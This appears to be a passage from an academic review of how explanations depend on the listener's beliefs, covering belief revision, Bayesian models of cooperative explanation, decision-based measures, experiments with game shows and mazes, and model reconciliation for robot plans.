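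Halpern and Pearl partly answer this with a more general definition for listeners who are unsure how causes work, in which an explanation combines some causal information with a fact. EX2 then applies only to situations that agree with the causal information. "Thatch makes houses catch fire, and this roof was thatched" would pass EX2. It would still fail EX4, because the general version also requires the fact to be new to the listener, and the neighbour could see the roof. Similarly, Halpern and Pearl say that Mr Johansson's friend needs to hear how asbestos is connected with cancer, but their definition doesn't allow this as an explanation unless it comes with some fact that he didn't know. The thatched house is therefore a better counterexample to EX4 than to EX2.

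The example against EX3 involves a stolen carton of milk. Its owner knows that Charlie, Dana or both drank from it, and he wants to confront whoever did. If both did, the best answer names both. But "Charlie drank it" satisfies EX2 on its own, so adding Dana is unnecessary and the longer answer fails EX3. Halpern and Pearl could reply that "Charlie and Dana" is two explanations in one sentence. That seems reasonable, but under their definition the owner would still have no reason to want the second explanation.

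The example against EX4 is the most persuasive. A man arrives late to meet a friend who is famously punctual, and sees that the friend is cross. He knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether another is that he forgot the friend's birthday the week before. He asks someone else why the friend is angry, and she says, "Because you were late." He already knew that, but he can infer from her answer that the birthday wasn't a reason, because she would have mentioned it if it were. An explanation can therefore inform a listener by what it leaves out, and a definition that compares only the explanation's words with the listener's beliefs does not account for this.

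More recent versions of the definition relax both conditions about what the listener knows. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) reviews a version in which the listener need not be sure of the fact, but must think it possible that X and the fact are both true. If he already knows X, it can still be an explanation, but a trivial one. "You were late" would presumably count as trivial, even though it settled the man's question. This version adds a requirement that bringing X about would produce the fact in every situation the listener thinks possible. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) uses the same version and gives an example in which either lightning or a dropped match explains a forest fire relative to one set of situations, but only the two together explain it relative to another.

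Halpern and Pass illustrate the revised conditions with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suppose the listener knows that both threw and that the bottle broke, but not whose rock hit first. Then "Suzy and Billy both threw" is a trivial explanation, because he already knows it. If he isn't sure whether both threw or only Suzy did, the same explanation is nontrivial.

Their main purpose is to make the definition independent of causal models, the systems of equations Halpern and Pearl used. They say, roughly, that A caused B if there is some true statement C such that, if C had still been true and A had not, B would not have happened. This definition makes sense in any theory that gives meaning to statements about what would have happened. They prove that, with a suitable choice of statements for C, it agrees with the old definition wherever the old one applies. It also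 allows causes that the old one couldn't express, including beliefs. If Mary didn't mention the hole to Bob because she believed he knew about it, her belief can now be the cause of her silence.

### Explanations that contradict the listener

All of these definitions fail when the listener has ruled out the cause. Suppose Bob is certain that it did not rain. Then K contains no situation where it rained, so "It rained" fails EX4. It also fails the revised conditions of Halpern and Pass, which require Bob to think X possible. Gärdenfors's definition fails if P⁻(rain) is 0, because the probability of a wet floor given rain is then undefined. But people often explain things by correcting each other, and Mary's remark would surely explain the wet floor to Bob even if he had been certain that it did not rain.

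An older definition from logic has the same limitation. It resembles Hempel's, but its premises include the listener's background theory. A statement E explains an observation O, given a theory T, if T and E together entail O and do not contradict each other. In Shvo and colleagues' formal version of the wet-floor story, Bob believes that the floor is not wet. Any E that, together with his beliefs, entails a wet floor must contradict those beliefs, so by this definition nothing can explain the wet floor to him.

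Shvo and colleagues ask instead what Bob will believe once he has absorbed the remark. They rely on the idea of belief revision, in which a person who accepts something new gives up whatever he must to avoid contradicting himself. The standard rules for this are the AGM postulates, which have Gärdenfors's initial in the middle. Write B(i, β) for "agent i believes β", and put [α]ᵢ in front of a statement that is true after agent i has revised his beliefs by α. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. Then α explains β for agent i if

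[α]ᵢ( B(i, β) ∧ ¬B(i, ⊥) ).

Shvo and colleagues write Expl(i, α, β) to mean that after accepting α, the listener i believes β and does not believe a contradiction. They prove that, for ordinary statements about the world and a listener who follows the AGM postulates, everything that counted as an explanation under the older definition still does. If α is consistent with what the listener believes, he adds it to his beliefs and draws the conclusion as before. The only explanations the new definition adds are those that require him to give up a belief.

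An explainer can only act on what she believes about this process. Shvo and colleagues therefore say that α explains β for agent j *from agent i's perspective* if i believes that it does, or B(i, Expl(j, α, β)). In their version of the story, all three housemates believe that if it rains and the roof has a hole, the floor gets wet, and each believes that the others believe it. The rest goes as follows, with "wet", "rain" and "hole" for the three statements:

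| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(Mary, wet) ∧ B(Mary, hole) ∧ B(Mary, rain) | Mary believes that the floor is wet, that the roof has a hole and that it rained. |
| B(Mary, B(Bob, ¬wet)) ∧ B(Mary, B(Bob, ¬rain)) ∧ B(Mary, B(Bob, hole)) | She thinks Bob believes that the floor is dry and that it didn't rain, but that the roof has a hole. |
| B(Mary, B(Tom, ¬wet)) ∧ B(Mary, B(Tom, rain)) ∧ B(Mary, B(Tom, ¬hole)) | She thinks Tom believes that the floor is dry and that it rained, but that the roof has no hole. |
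| B(Mary, Expl(Bob, rain, wet)) | From her perspective, the rain explains the wet floor for Bob. |
| B(Mary, Expl(Tom, hole, wet)) | From her perspective, the hole explains the wet floor for Tom. |

The bottom two rows do not follow from the others by logic alone; they also depend on how Bob revises his beliefs. When Mary tells him that it rained, he gives up his belief that the night was dry. He now believes that it rained, that the roof has a hole, that rain through a hole wets the floor, and that the floor is dry. These can't all be true, so he has to give up another one. Mary expects him to give up the belief that the floor is dry. But if he had just walked across the kitchen in his socks, he might conclude instead that the handyman had come early and mended the roof, and then her remark would not have explained anything to him. The AGM postulates permit either response. Shvo and colleagues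 therefore assume that the housemates revise their beliefs "in a sensible way" and that each knows the others do.

The notation also covers several listeners hearing the same remark. If Mary is speaking to both men and wants both to understand, she can say that it rained and that there is a hole in the roof. If she wants only Bob to work out that the floor is wet, she can say just that it rained. Explanations can also be about beliefs. If Bob asks why Tom doesn't know that the floor is wet, Mary can answer that Tom doesn't think there is a hole. Shvo and colleagues also define a weaker kind of explanation, after which the listener merely stops believing that β is false. Bob would have this kind of explanation if he came to think that the floor might be wet.

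Their definition is worse than Halpern and Pearl's in one respect, because it contains no condition about causes. Suppose Mary tells Bob that her socks are soaked from crossing the kitchen. He would come to believe that the floor is wet, his beliefs would be consistent, and by the definition she would have explained the wet floor to him. But she has given him evidence that the floor is wet, which Chajewska and Halpern would call an explanation of a belief. Even telling him "The floor is wet" would satisfy the definition if he believed her.

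The definition also works badly for the most ordinary kind of request, in which the listener already believes the thing he wants explained. Suppose Bob has seen the puddle and asks Mary why it is there. Almost anything she says will pass the test. If she tells him that her train was late, he still believes that the floor is wet and he doesn't contradict himself, so by the definition the late train explains the puddle. Shvo and colleagues avoid this in their example by having both men start out believing that the floor is dry. Gärdenfors's contraction is one way to repair the definition. Mary would ask what Bob would believe if he forgot about the puddle but kept his other beliefs, and whether her remark would then lead him to expect a puddle. The late train would fail this test, but the wet socks would still pass, and only a condition like EX2 would exclude them.

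The definition also doesn't require Mary to believe what she tells Bob, so Shvo and colleagues treat sincerity as a separate requirement. Mary can be wrong in believing that a remark will explain something to Bob, and their definition of adequacy addresses this problem.

### What people do for different listeners

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, investigated whether people adjust their explanations to what others know. Psychologists had generally studied how people explain events in terms of universal laws of thinking, independent of any conversation. Slugoski and colleagues objected to this, drawing on philosophers of ordinary language. In their experiments, as Shvo and colleagues summarise them, people gave different explanations to different listeners, depending on what they thought each listener believed. This is good evidence that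 people do something like what Mary does, but people could adjust their explanations in this way and still misjudge what their listeners needed.

The experiments belong to a line of research that treats explaining as part of a conversation. Hilton (1991) outlines such an account in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, emphasising conversational constraints, what would have happened otherwise, and the cases with which a listener compares the event.

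People also adapt their explanations to the listener's interests. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students fitted their explanations to the researcher's presumed interests. Under Shvo and colleagues' definition, a listener's interests alone cannot change what counts as an explanation. They prove that two listeners who hold the same beliefs, and would revise them in the same way, have exactly the same explanations available. To represent a listener who would rather hear about one cause than another, they have to add a separate ranking of explanations by preference.

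## Choosing what to say from a model of the listener

A definition of explanation separates statements that would explain something to a listener from those that wouldn't, but several statements may qualify, and the explainer still has to choose among them. Mary could tell Bob that it rained, that it rained and the water came through the hole, or everything she knows about the roof, and he would understand why the floor is wet in any of these cases. Cognitive scientists and researchers in automated planning have proposed procedures for making this choice, all of which use some model of the listener. An explainer who changes her mind about the listener may therefore say something different even if she has learned nothing new about what she is explaining.

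### What a question reveals

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, treat a "why?" question as a sign that something surprised the asker, and so as evidence about his mental model. The explainer works out which gaps or mistakes in that model would have made the event surprising, then chooses words to correct them. The events he didn't ask about are also evidence, since the asker presumably expected them.

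Let m be a model of the world that the listener might have, and eₜ the event he sees at time t. The event surprises him if p(eₜ | m), its probability according to m, is below some threshold. Chandra and colleagues assume that he is fairly likely to ask about a surprising event and very unlikely to ask about an unsurprising one. If his first question comes at time t, then by Bayes' rule

p(m | question) ∝ p(m) × p(asks about eₜ | m) × [1 − p(asks about e₁ | m)] × … × [1 − p(asks about eₜ₋₁ | m)].

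The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is what the explainer believed about the listener beforehand, the second comes from the listener's question, and the others come from his earlier silences.

Suppose Mary has lost track of what Bob knows. She thinks he knows about either the hole or the rain, but not both, and considers each equally likely. On his way to the kitchen, he passed a note about calling the handyman and said nothing. If he hadn't known about the hole, the note would have surprised him, and he would have asked about it with a probability of, say, 0.8. If he had known, the probability would have been 0.01. So he was much more likely to stay silent if he knew about the hole (0.99) than if he didn't (0.2). The puddle would surprise him either way, so his question about it doesn't help Mary tell which one he knows about. She concludes that he probably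 knows about the hole but not the rain, with a probability of 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.2), or about 83%.

Next she decides what to say. Write r(m, u) for the model that a listener with model m ends up with after hearing the remark u. Chandra and colleagues define the value of u as

V(u) = E[ p(eₜ | r(m, u)) + γ p(eₜ₊₁ | r(m, u)) + γ² p(eₜ₊₂ | r(m, u)) + … ],

where E is an average over the models he may have, weighted by how likely Mary thinks each one is. The first term measures how well his corrected model accounts for the puddle. The later terms concern events still to come, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much she cares about sparing him further confusion.

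She subtracts a cost, c(u), from V(u). Part of the cost grows with the length of the remark. The rest is a "social cost" for telling him things he already knows, which can sound condescending and make him doubt that she has understood his question. She makes each remark with a probability proportional to exp(β(V(u) − c(u))), so she tends to choose the better ones, and more reliably when β is large.

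To continue the example, suppose that we ignore future events and that Mary gets a penalty of 0.1 for each statement, plus another 0.2 if Bob already knew it. Suppose also that someone who knows about both the rain and the hole gives a wet floor a probability of 1, and anyone else gives it 0.01.

| Mary's remark | Value | Cost of length | Expected social cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It rained." | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
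| "There is a hole in the roof." | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| "It rained, and there is a hole in the roof." | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Her best remark is "It rained." Without the social penalty, mentioning both facts would be better, scoring 0.80 against 0.73 for "It rained." She should also mention both if Bob had never passed the note, because "It rained" would then have a 50% chance of telling him only what he already knew, and its total score would fall to about 0.31.

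Chandra and colleagues describe Mary's aim as maximising the listener's future utility, but V(u) measures only how well he can account for events. V(u) extends Gärdenfors's idea that explanations reduce surprise, applying it to future events and to a listener whose beliefs the explainer has to guess. Like Gärdenfors's definition, it doesn't by itself limit Mary to citing causes.

### Testing it on walks through a town

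Chandra and colleagues tested the model with stories about a small town that has two convenience stores, a bank and an ATM. Alice is taking a friend to buy him a snack. She would normally walk straight to the nearest store, but there are four possible complications: the main street may be closed for a parade, West-Mart may be closed for renovations, the bank workers may be on strike, and Alice may need cash. Her friend asks why they are going in that direction. He may be right or wrong about each complication, so he could have any of 2⁴ = 16 models of the situation. For each complication, Alice can say that it applies, say that it doesn't, or leave it out, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible explanations, though Chandra and colleagues allowed her only the true ones.

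They recruited 100 people online and excluded five who failed most of the comprehension checks. Each participant completed nine rounds, drawn from 15 scenarios, and ticked the statements that Alice should make. The full model matched how often people ticked each statement with an r² of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chandra and colleagues then removed parts of the model to find out which ones mattered:

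| Version of the model | r² |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice assumes that her friend thinks nothing unusual is going on | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores his future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but Alice considers how he will interpret her choice of words | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

The social cost made the largest difference. Without it, the model sometimes had Alice add that the main street was open, which participants almost never chose. Future confusion mattered in particular scenarios. In one, Alice needs cash and the bank is closed. Those two facts are enough to explain the turn her friend asks about, but participants also had her mention that the main street was closed, because he would otherwise be puzzled again on the way back from the ATM.

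Inferring the friend's beliefs from his behaviour, the most distinctive step in the theory, improved the fit by only 0.02, though it helped in a few cases. In one scenario, the friend walks east without comment and asks his question when they turn south. Participants preferred "I don't need cash" to "West-Mart is closed". The full model accounts for this preference by inferring that the friend probably already knew West-Mart was closed, since walking east would otherwise have puzzled him. The version without this inference rates the two answers equally. But Chandra and colleagues fitted every version to the same answers they scored it on, and a gain this small is weak evidence that people infer a listener's beliefs from what he has done. Alice's friend gave few clues, so a longer conversation might have shown a larger gain. The experiment is much better evidence that people leave out what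 they assume a listener already knows.

### Explaining for a decision

A listener may also want an explanation to help decide what to do. Harding and colleagues reject most of Halpern and Pearl's conditions as too strict, but keep the requirement that an explanation cite a cause. They judge an explanation's quality by the decision it leads to, and develop this measure using three imaginary people.

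One is a listener who takes words literally. When he hears "E because X", he rules out every situation in which X was not a cause of E, and leaves the relative probabilities of the others alone. An explainer foresees how he will react. She considers what he would do after each possible answer, and tends to give the answer that leads to the best result for him, minus the effort of producing and understanding it. Finally, a more sophisticated listener knows that she chooses in this way, and draws conclusions from her choice as well as from her words. For an explanation X in the actual situation w, Harding and colleagues define

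Goodness(X, w) = Σₐ π(a | X) R(a, w) − Σₐ π(a) R(a, w).

Here R(a, w) is the reward for taking action a in situation w, π(a | X) is the probability that the sophisticated listener takes that action after hearing X, and π(a) is the probability that he takes it with no explanation. Goodness is positive if the explanation helped him and negative if it left him worse off than no explanation.

This accounts for the latecomer who learned something from "Because you were late". He will apologise to his friend for being late, and he wonders whether to apologise for forgetting the birthday as well. Harding and colleagues give the right apology a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. If he thinks the birthday is as likely to matter as not, he can only guess, and his average reward is 0. A literal listener would still be guessing after hearing "Because you were late", since he already knew that. But if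 the birthday had mattered, the explainer would have mentioned it, because mentioning it would have led even a literal listener to the right apology. The sophisticated listener realises this, apologises only for being late, and gets 1. The explanation therefore has a goodness of 1, although it cites only a cause he already knew about.

Philosophers have long listed "explanatory virtues", features that make one true explanation better than another. Harding and colleagues derive five of them from their measure, including fit with the listener's interests. Suppose both the thatched roof and the drought were necessary for the house to burn down, and a neighbour with a thatched roof is deciding whether to replace it. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" rule out equally many of the possibilities he is considering, but only the first rules out the possibility that thatch is harmless.

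With the payoffs Harding and colleagues chose, this example works less well than it appears to. Replacing the roof is worth 0, and keeping it is worth 1 if thatch is harmless and −1 otherwise. The neighbour considers four causal structures equally likely, and thatch is harmless in only one of them, so keeping the roof is worth −0.5 on average. If he always takes the best option, he will replace the roof whatever anyone tells him. The thatch answer does better only because listeners in the model sometimes make mistakes, and they make fewer when the choice is clearer. If keeping a safe roof were worth 5, the example would work, because he would keep his roof after hearing about the drought and replace it after hearing about the thatch.

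Another of the virtues, fit with the listener's knowledge, follows in a similar way. If the neighbour may instead be thinking of moving to a wetter area, and the explainer doesn't know which decision he faces, the thatch and drought answers are equally useful. Once the neighbour learns from someone else that the drought contributed, only the thatch answer can still help him.

Often the explainer has no idea why the listener is asking. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine the explainer playing a "manipulation game". The explainer picks one possible cause and scores a point if changing it would change the outcome, under conditions drawn at random according to how common they are. Suppose 20% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 80% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference in the 80% of cases with a drought, while ending the drought makes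 a difference only to the 20% of houses with thatch. The explainer should therefore cite the thatch, the rarer cause. If either one is enough to start a fire, the numbers are reversed and the explainer should cite the drought. Earlier experiments had found both preferences, for rare causes when an outcome needs all of them and for common causes when one is enough. The explainer also has a reason in this game to cite causes whose effects hold across many background conditions, which is a third virtue on the list.

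Explainers are brief because communicating takes effort. An explainer should tell the owner of the stolen milk that both Charlie and Dana drank it, unless naming the second culprit takes more effort than the information is worth to him. The effort also depends on the wording. "A short circuit" and "the most noteworthy event of the year" may refer to the same cause of a fire, but most listeners would have to work harder to understand the second.

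The last virtue is the right level of detail. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. An explainer should tell someone who wants to buy more targets that the pigeon pecked because the target was red. If the explainer says "because it was scarlet", the buyer will assume that other shades of red won't work, since otherwise the explainer would have said "red".

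These are all small invented cases with invented payoffs, and Harding and colleagues report no new experiment. The derivations show that a concern for usefulness would be enough to produce the five preferences, but not that people have them for that reason. The manipulation game is also a strained account of curiosity, since Ptolemy's readers were curious about planets they could not move. Chandra and colleagues rule out false statements in advance, but Harding and colleagues' formula for the explainer does not. In the apology example, the explainer could falsely blame the birthday, and refrains only because that would lead to a worse apology.

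### Which switch to name

Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, in *Do as I explain*, tested the idea that people choose explanations by how useful they are to the listener. They had 590 people play an imaginary game show in which two switches come on at random, a blue one 80% of the time and an orange one 20% of the time. Some participants tried to win points, and others tried to avoid losing them. In one part of the game a point depended on both switches coming on, and in another either was enough. Each participant had a teammate who knew these rules but not how likely each switch was to come on. After a round in which both switches came on, the teammate asked why the team had scored (or lost) a point. Participants could name the blue switch, name the orange one, or say the two explanations were equally good.

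The teammate would get to influence one switch in the next round. Depending on the group, she could turn it on for certain, raise its chance of coming on by 20 percentage points, or set that chance to 90%. When the aim was to avoid losing points, she could turn it off, lower the chance by 20 points, or set it to 10%. The better switch to choose depends on all of these details, as four of the combinations show:

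| Rule | What the teammate can do | Chance of a good result with the orange switch | With the blue switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a point if both come on | Turn one on | 80% | 20% |
| Win a point if either comes on | Add 20 percentage points | 88% | 100% |
| Win a point if either comes on | Set the chance to 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Lose a point if either comes on | Set the chance to 10% | 18% | 72% |

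The second and third rows have the same rule, the same probabilities and the same round to explain. Only the teammate's powers differ, and the better switch changes from blue to orange. A theory that people simply prefer rare causes, or common ones, would not predict this change.

Kirfel and colleagues assumed that participants weigh accuracy against relevance, meaning the teammate's chances if she acts on the switch they name. Both switches were on and both were causes, so the researchers gave an accuracy of 1 to answering that the explanations were equally good and 0 to naming either switch. The predictions of a model combining relevance and accuracy correlated with participants' choices at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for relevance alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. For the situation in the first row, the combined model predicts that 53% will name the orange switch, 9% the blue one, and 38%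 neither.

The evidence for relevance is good, since people's answers changed depending on what the teammate could do. The evidence for accuracy is weaker. Participants were more reluctant to single out a switch when explaining than when choosing one for themselves, and the accuracy term accounts for this. But participants who were unsure how the teammate would interpret the answer might also have called the explanations equally good.

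Another doubt is whether naming a switch in this game is an explanation. Harding and colleagues insist that explaining is more than recommending. The neighbour replaces his roof because he has learned that thatch can cause fires. The teammate, however, already knows how the switches produce points. From "because the orange switch turned on", she can learn at most something about how often each switch comes on, and the model doesn't include even that inference. In the model, she simply acts on the switch that the participant names.

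### Directions through a maze

In the studies of the town and the switches, participants chose explanations for imaginary listeners. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, gave explanations to real listeners and measured how well they did. The explanations were about how to do something rather than why something happened. Fifty people each saw 24 maps of a grid-like dungeon and wrote messages, 1,200 in total, to help a partner who would see only the nearby squares find a hidden treasure.

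Zhou and colleagues scored the messages with a simulated listener. A language model, DeepSeek R1, turned each message into a rough program that favoured certain moves and marked certain areas as promising. A planning program then followed this guidance through the maze, seeing only what a partner would see, and went back to the language model for a new interpretation whenever it got stuck. The score was

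U = −α × (average number of reinterpretations) − β × (shortest successful path) + γ × (share of attempts that reached the treasure),

with α, β and γ setting the importance of each part. From the scores, Zhou and colleagues picked a good, a medium and a bad message for every map.

Another 50 people rated how helpful these messages were, 50 navigated the maps with no message, and 150 navigated with one message per map. Ratings rose with the scores, by about 18 points from bad to medium and again from medium to good. Messages shortened people's paths by about 7.7 steps on average, and each higher quality level shortened them by about 3.7 more. Zhou and colleagues also predicted the ratings from this score together with two simpler ones, one based on the message's length and the other on a simulation with no intermediate program. Only the full score clearly contributed to the prediction.

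The simulated listener was an imperfect stand-in for a human one. Fifteen messages that people found very helpful did not work well for the program. They averaged 35 words, and 60% of them gave explicit step counts, so one misplaced step could lead the program to make a mistake. Another 19 messages worked well for the program but not for human raters. These averaged 17 words and tended to mention little besides a landmark. An explainer who tested messages only on the program would learn to write too tersely for people.

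These experiments show that simulating a listener can identify helpful explanations, but they are weaker evidence that the writers did anything similar when they chose their words. Writers gave longer directions on maps with more corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn has worse consequences, while the distance to the treasure did not affect the length. This is consistent with writers imagining a partner's mistakes, but a map with many corridors also has more to describe. The simulated listener also always had the same abilities and background knowledge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model would infer what a particular listener knows from his behaviour, as Alice does with her friend.

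### Reconciling two models of a plan

A partner in the maze has too little information. Other listeners have a complete model of the task, but it differs from the explainer's, and a plan that is sensible in one model may look foolish in the other. Earlier planning programs explained their plans in terms of their own models, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call a soliloquy in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They proposed model reconciliation instead, in which the planner explains a plan by telling the listener which differences between its model and hers make the plan look wrong.

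Their example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and an adjustable torso. It has to carry a block from one place to another, and its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person watching it expects the same plan without the tuck. Her model differs from the robot's in three ways:

1. She doesn't know that the robot must tuck its arm before it moves.
2. She doesn't know that it must crouch, lowering its torso, before it moves.
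3. She doesn't know that tucking the arm also makes it crouch.

The robot may not need to tell her all three facts. The next table shows the shortest plan in her corrected model for each combination of facts she might learn. Each action counts as one step.

| Facts she learns | Shortest plan in her model | Is the robot's plan as good? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | No, the tuck looks unnecessary |
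| 1 | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| 2 | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, she thinks the robot forgot to crouch |
| 3 | Pick up, move, put down | No, the tuck looks unnecessary |
| 1 and 2 | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | No, she thinks the robot forgot to crouch |
| 1 and 3 | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |

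Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The planner's plan π is the cheapest in its own model but not in the listener's. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *complete* if it changes the listener's model into a model M′ in which C(π, M′) = C*(M′), so that no other plan looks better to her. The shortest complete explanation is called *minimally complete*, and in the example it is fact 1 alone.

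A planner finds the smallest set of corrections by searching through models instead of plans. It writes each model as a set of small facts, such as "moving requires a tucked arm", and starts from the listener's set. It tries each correction that would bring the listener's model closer to its own, first singly, then in pairs, and so on. Each time, it solves the planning problem again in the corrected model, and it stops once its own plan is optimal there. To save time, it first tries corrections to actions that appear in its own plan or in the one that currently looks best to the listener.

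Fact 1 is enough to explain the plan at first, but if the listener later learns fact 2, that the robot has to crouch before moving, the plan will look wrong to her again. Chakraborti and colleagues compare such partial explanations to teaching Newtonian physics at school and relativity at university. They call an explanation *monotonic* if it is complete and stays complete however many of the remaining differences she discovers. The shortest such explanation is *minimally monotonic*. Here it takes two facts, either 1 and 3 or 2 and 3. Chakraborti and colleagues give the second pair, which leaves out fact 1 although that fact was enough by itself at first.

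To find a minimally monotonic explanation, the planner starts with its own model and removes facts, looking for the largest set it can leave out without making the plan look wrong. Suppose leaving out fact 3 alone makes the plan look wrong. The planner can then skip every larger set that includes fact 3. If it can leave out fact 1 or fact 2, but not both, it leaves out one of them and tells the listener the rest.

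Even a monotonic explanation may leave the listener with a mistake that matters. Someone who has learned facts 2 and 3 agrees that the robot's plan is as short as any other, but she also thinks that crouching would work just as well as tucking. If she later steers the robot herself, she may have it crouch and then move with its arm stretched out, and Chakraborti and colleagues warn that skipping these preparations can topple it. An explanation that works for the plan she asked about can therefore still lead her to bad decisions later, whereas Harding and colleagues would want it to improve those decisions.

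Chakraborti and colleagues compared these searches with two cruder methods. The first lists every difference between the models, which is complete and monotonic but often long. The second lists only the differences that concern actions in the planner's plan. This list may still be too long, since it would include all three facts about the Fetch. It may also omit a difference that matters, such as a false belief that the robot could push the block along the floor.

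They tested the methods on four problems in each of three standard planning domains, creating the listener's model by deleting random parts of the planner's. In BlocksWorld, which involves stacking blocks, the models differed in ten ways. Minimally complete explanations contained two or three of these differences and minimally monotonic ones three to five. In a domain about rovers, one or two differences out of ten were enough. In Logistics, a delivery domain, the planner had to mention nearly all of the differences, four or five out of five.

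The searches were slow. For one BlocksWorld problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore tried a faster version, which replaces the test of whether the plan is optimal with simpler checks, such as whether every action contributes to the plan. It usually found explanations of the same size. But in two of the Logistics problems, it stopped at three differences when the smallest complete explanation had five, so those explanations must have been incomplete.

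### What the planner has to know beforehand

Model reconciliation assumes that the planner's model is the ground truth. Every correction must bring the listener's model closer to the planner's, so if the planner is wrong and the listener is right, the explanation will lead the listener to give up a true belief. This requirement also keeps explanations sincere. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without it, a planner could give explanations that contradict its own model.

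The other main assumption, made for the sake of the search, is that the planner has the listener's full model, in the same planning language as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues admit that in practice the planner would have to learn this model, and that what it learned might be less detailed than its own model or take a different form.

They also assume she can plan as well as the planner. If she can't, she might have a perfect model and still not see why the plan is good. Chandra and colleagues, whose framework has the same limitation, give the example of someone who knows the rules of chess and asks why an expert sacrificed her queen for a pawn. He needs to hear about the checkmate several moves later, even though he has no false belief to correct.

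Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a planner unsure of the listener's model consider several she might have and narrow them down through dialogue. Monotonic explanations already help somewhat. Suppose the robot isn't sure whether the listener knows that it has to crouch. If she doesn't know, fact 1 explains the tuck, but if she does, fact 1 leaves her thinking that the robot forgot to crouch. Facts 2 and 3 together work in both cases. A monotonic explanation works for anyone who already knows some of the facts on the robot's list, but it may fail for someone with a false belief that isn't on the list, for example that the robot can't tuck its arm while holding a block.

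Chandra and colleagues have built a tool that infers the listener's model from her question. It explains puzzling results in JavaScript to programmers. For example, adding two empty lists in JavaScript produces an empty piece of text, where most programmers would expect an error. When a user asks why, the tool constructs a faulty version of JavaScript that would have produced a different result, using faults that correspond to common misconceptions. It treats this version as the user's mental model and explains the result by correcting the faults. For the empty lists, it answers that the plus sign turns anything that isn't a number into text and joins the pieces together, and that an empty list turns into empty text. This approach replaces the assumption that the explainer knows the listener's model with two weaker ones, that her question comes from a misconception and that the misconception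 is a common one. If a programmer knows the rule and wants to know why the language was designed that way, the tool would correct a misconception she doesn't have.

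## When the explainer is wrong about the listener

An explainer who chooses her words using a model of the listener will sometimes choose badly because the model is wrong. But she doesn't have to know everything about him. Mary can be mistaken about Bob's politics or taste in music and still explain the wet floor to him well. Shvo and colleagues give a formal definition of adequacy that specifies how much she has to get right.

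### What adequacy requires

Mary's epistemic state is adequate with respect to Bob and the wet floor if, for every statement α,

B(Mary, Expl(Bob, α, wet)) if and only if Expl(Bob, α, wet).

The left side means that Mary thinks α would explain the wet floor to Bob, and the right side means that it really would. She must be right about which remarks would work and which would fail. This is demanding because it includes remarks she would never make. If she wrongly thought Bob would believe a story about a burst aquarium, her beliefs would be inadequate even if she never intended to tell it. She also has to be right about how Bob reasons.

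Adequacy determines which explanations would work but not which is best, so Shvo and colleagues also give each listener a ranking of explanations by preference. An explanation is optimal for Bob if it works for him and he prefers no other working explanation to it. Their Theorem 5 states that if Mary's beliefs are adequate and she is also right about Bob's ranking, then the explanations she considers optimal for Bob are exactly the ones that are optimal for him. This holds because she and Bob have the same list of working explanations in the same order, and therefore the same ones at the top.

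If Mary has the right list but the wrong ranking, she may explain roofing felt at length when Bob wanted one sentence. She may also choose a remark that fails if her ranking is right but her list is wrong. Getting both right is sufficient for choosing well, but not necessary. If her only mistake is about the aquarium story, and Bob would rank it last anyway, she will still choose well. The theorem only concerns what is best by Bob's own preferences, and neither condition requires the explanation to be true.

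If Mary and Bob had the same beliefs and revised them in the same way, she could use herself as a model of him. But people usually explain things because they know something the listener doesn't, and an explainer who does this will wrongly assume the listener already knows what she needs to tell him.

### Too much, too little, nothing at all

Shvo and colleagues describe three ways Mary can be wrong about what Bob believes. In one, she has forgotten that he was with her when she found the hole in the roof. She thinks he believes the roof is sound, so she tells him that it rained and that the roof has a hole. Bob understands why the floor is wet, but he already knew about the hole. Her beliefs are inadequate because she overlooked "It rained", which would have been enough. Shvo and colleagues treat this as a breach of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers should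 give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

If Mary instead confuses Bob with Tom and mentions only the hole, she says too little. She wrongly expects this remark to work, and she dismisses "It rained", which would have worked, because she thinks Bob already knows it.

In the remaining case, Mary wrongly thinks that Bob already believes the floor is wet, so she says nothing. Shvo and colleagues suggest that Mary can also offer an explanation before Bob asks, by looking for a "discrepancy", something she believes and he believes to be false. But she can act only on the discrepancies she thinks exist, and she doesn't know that Bob believes the floor is dry.

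The definition of adequacy fits this last case awkwardly. Since almost any remark counts as explaining a fact to someone who already believes it, Mary would have to think that nearly everything she could say would explain the wet floor to Bob. That makes her beliefs inadequate, but she keeps quiet because she thinks there is nothing to explain. An explainer can fail in a similar way when the listener has seen the puddle and she wrongly assumes he has also worked out the cause. She is right that he knows the floor is wet, but she still doesn't give him an explanation he needs.

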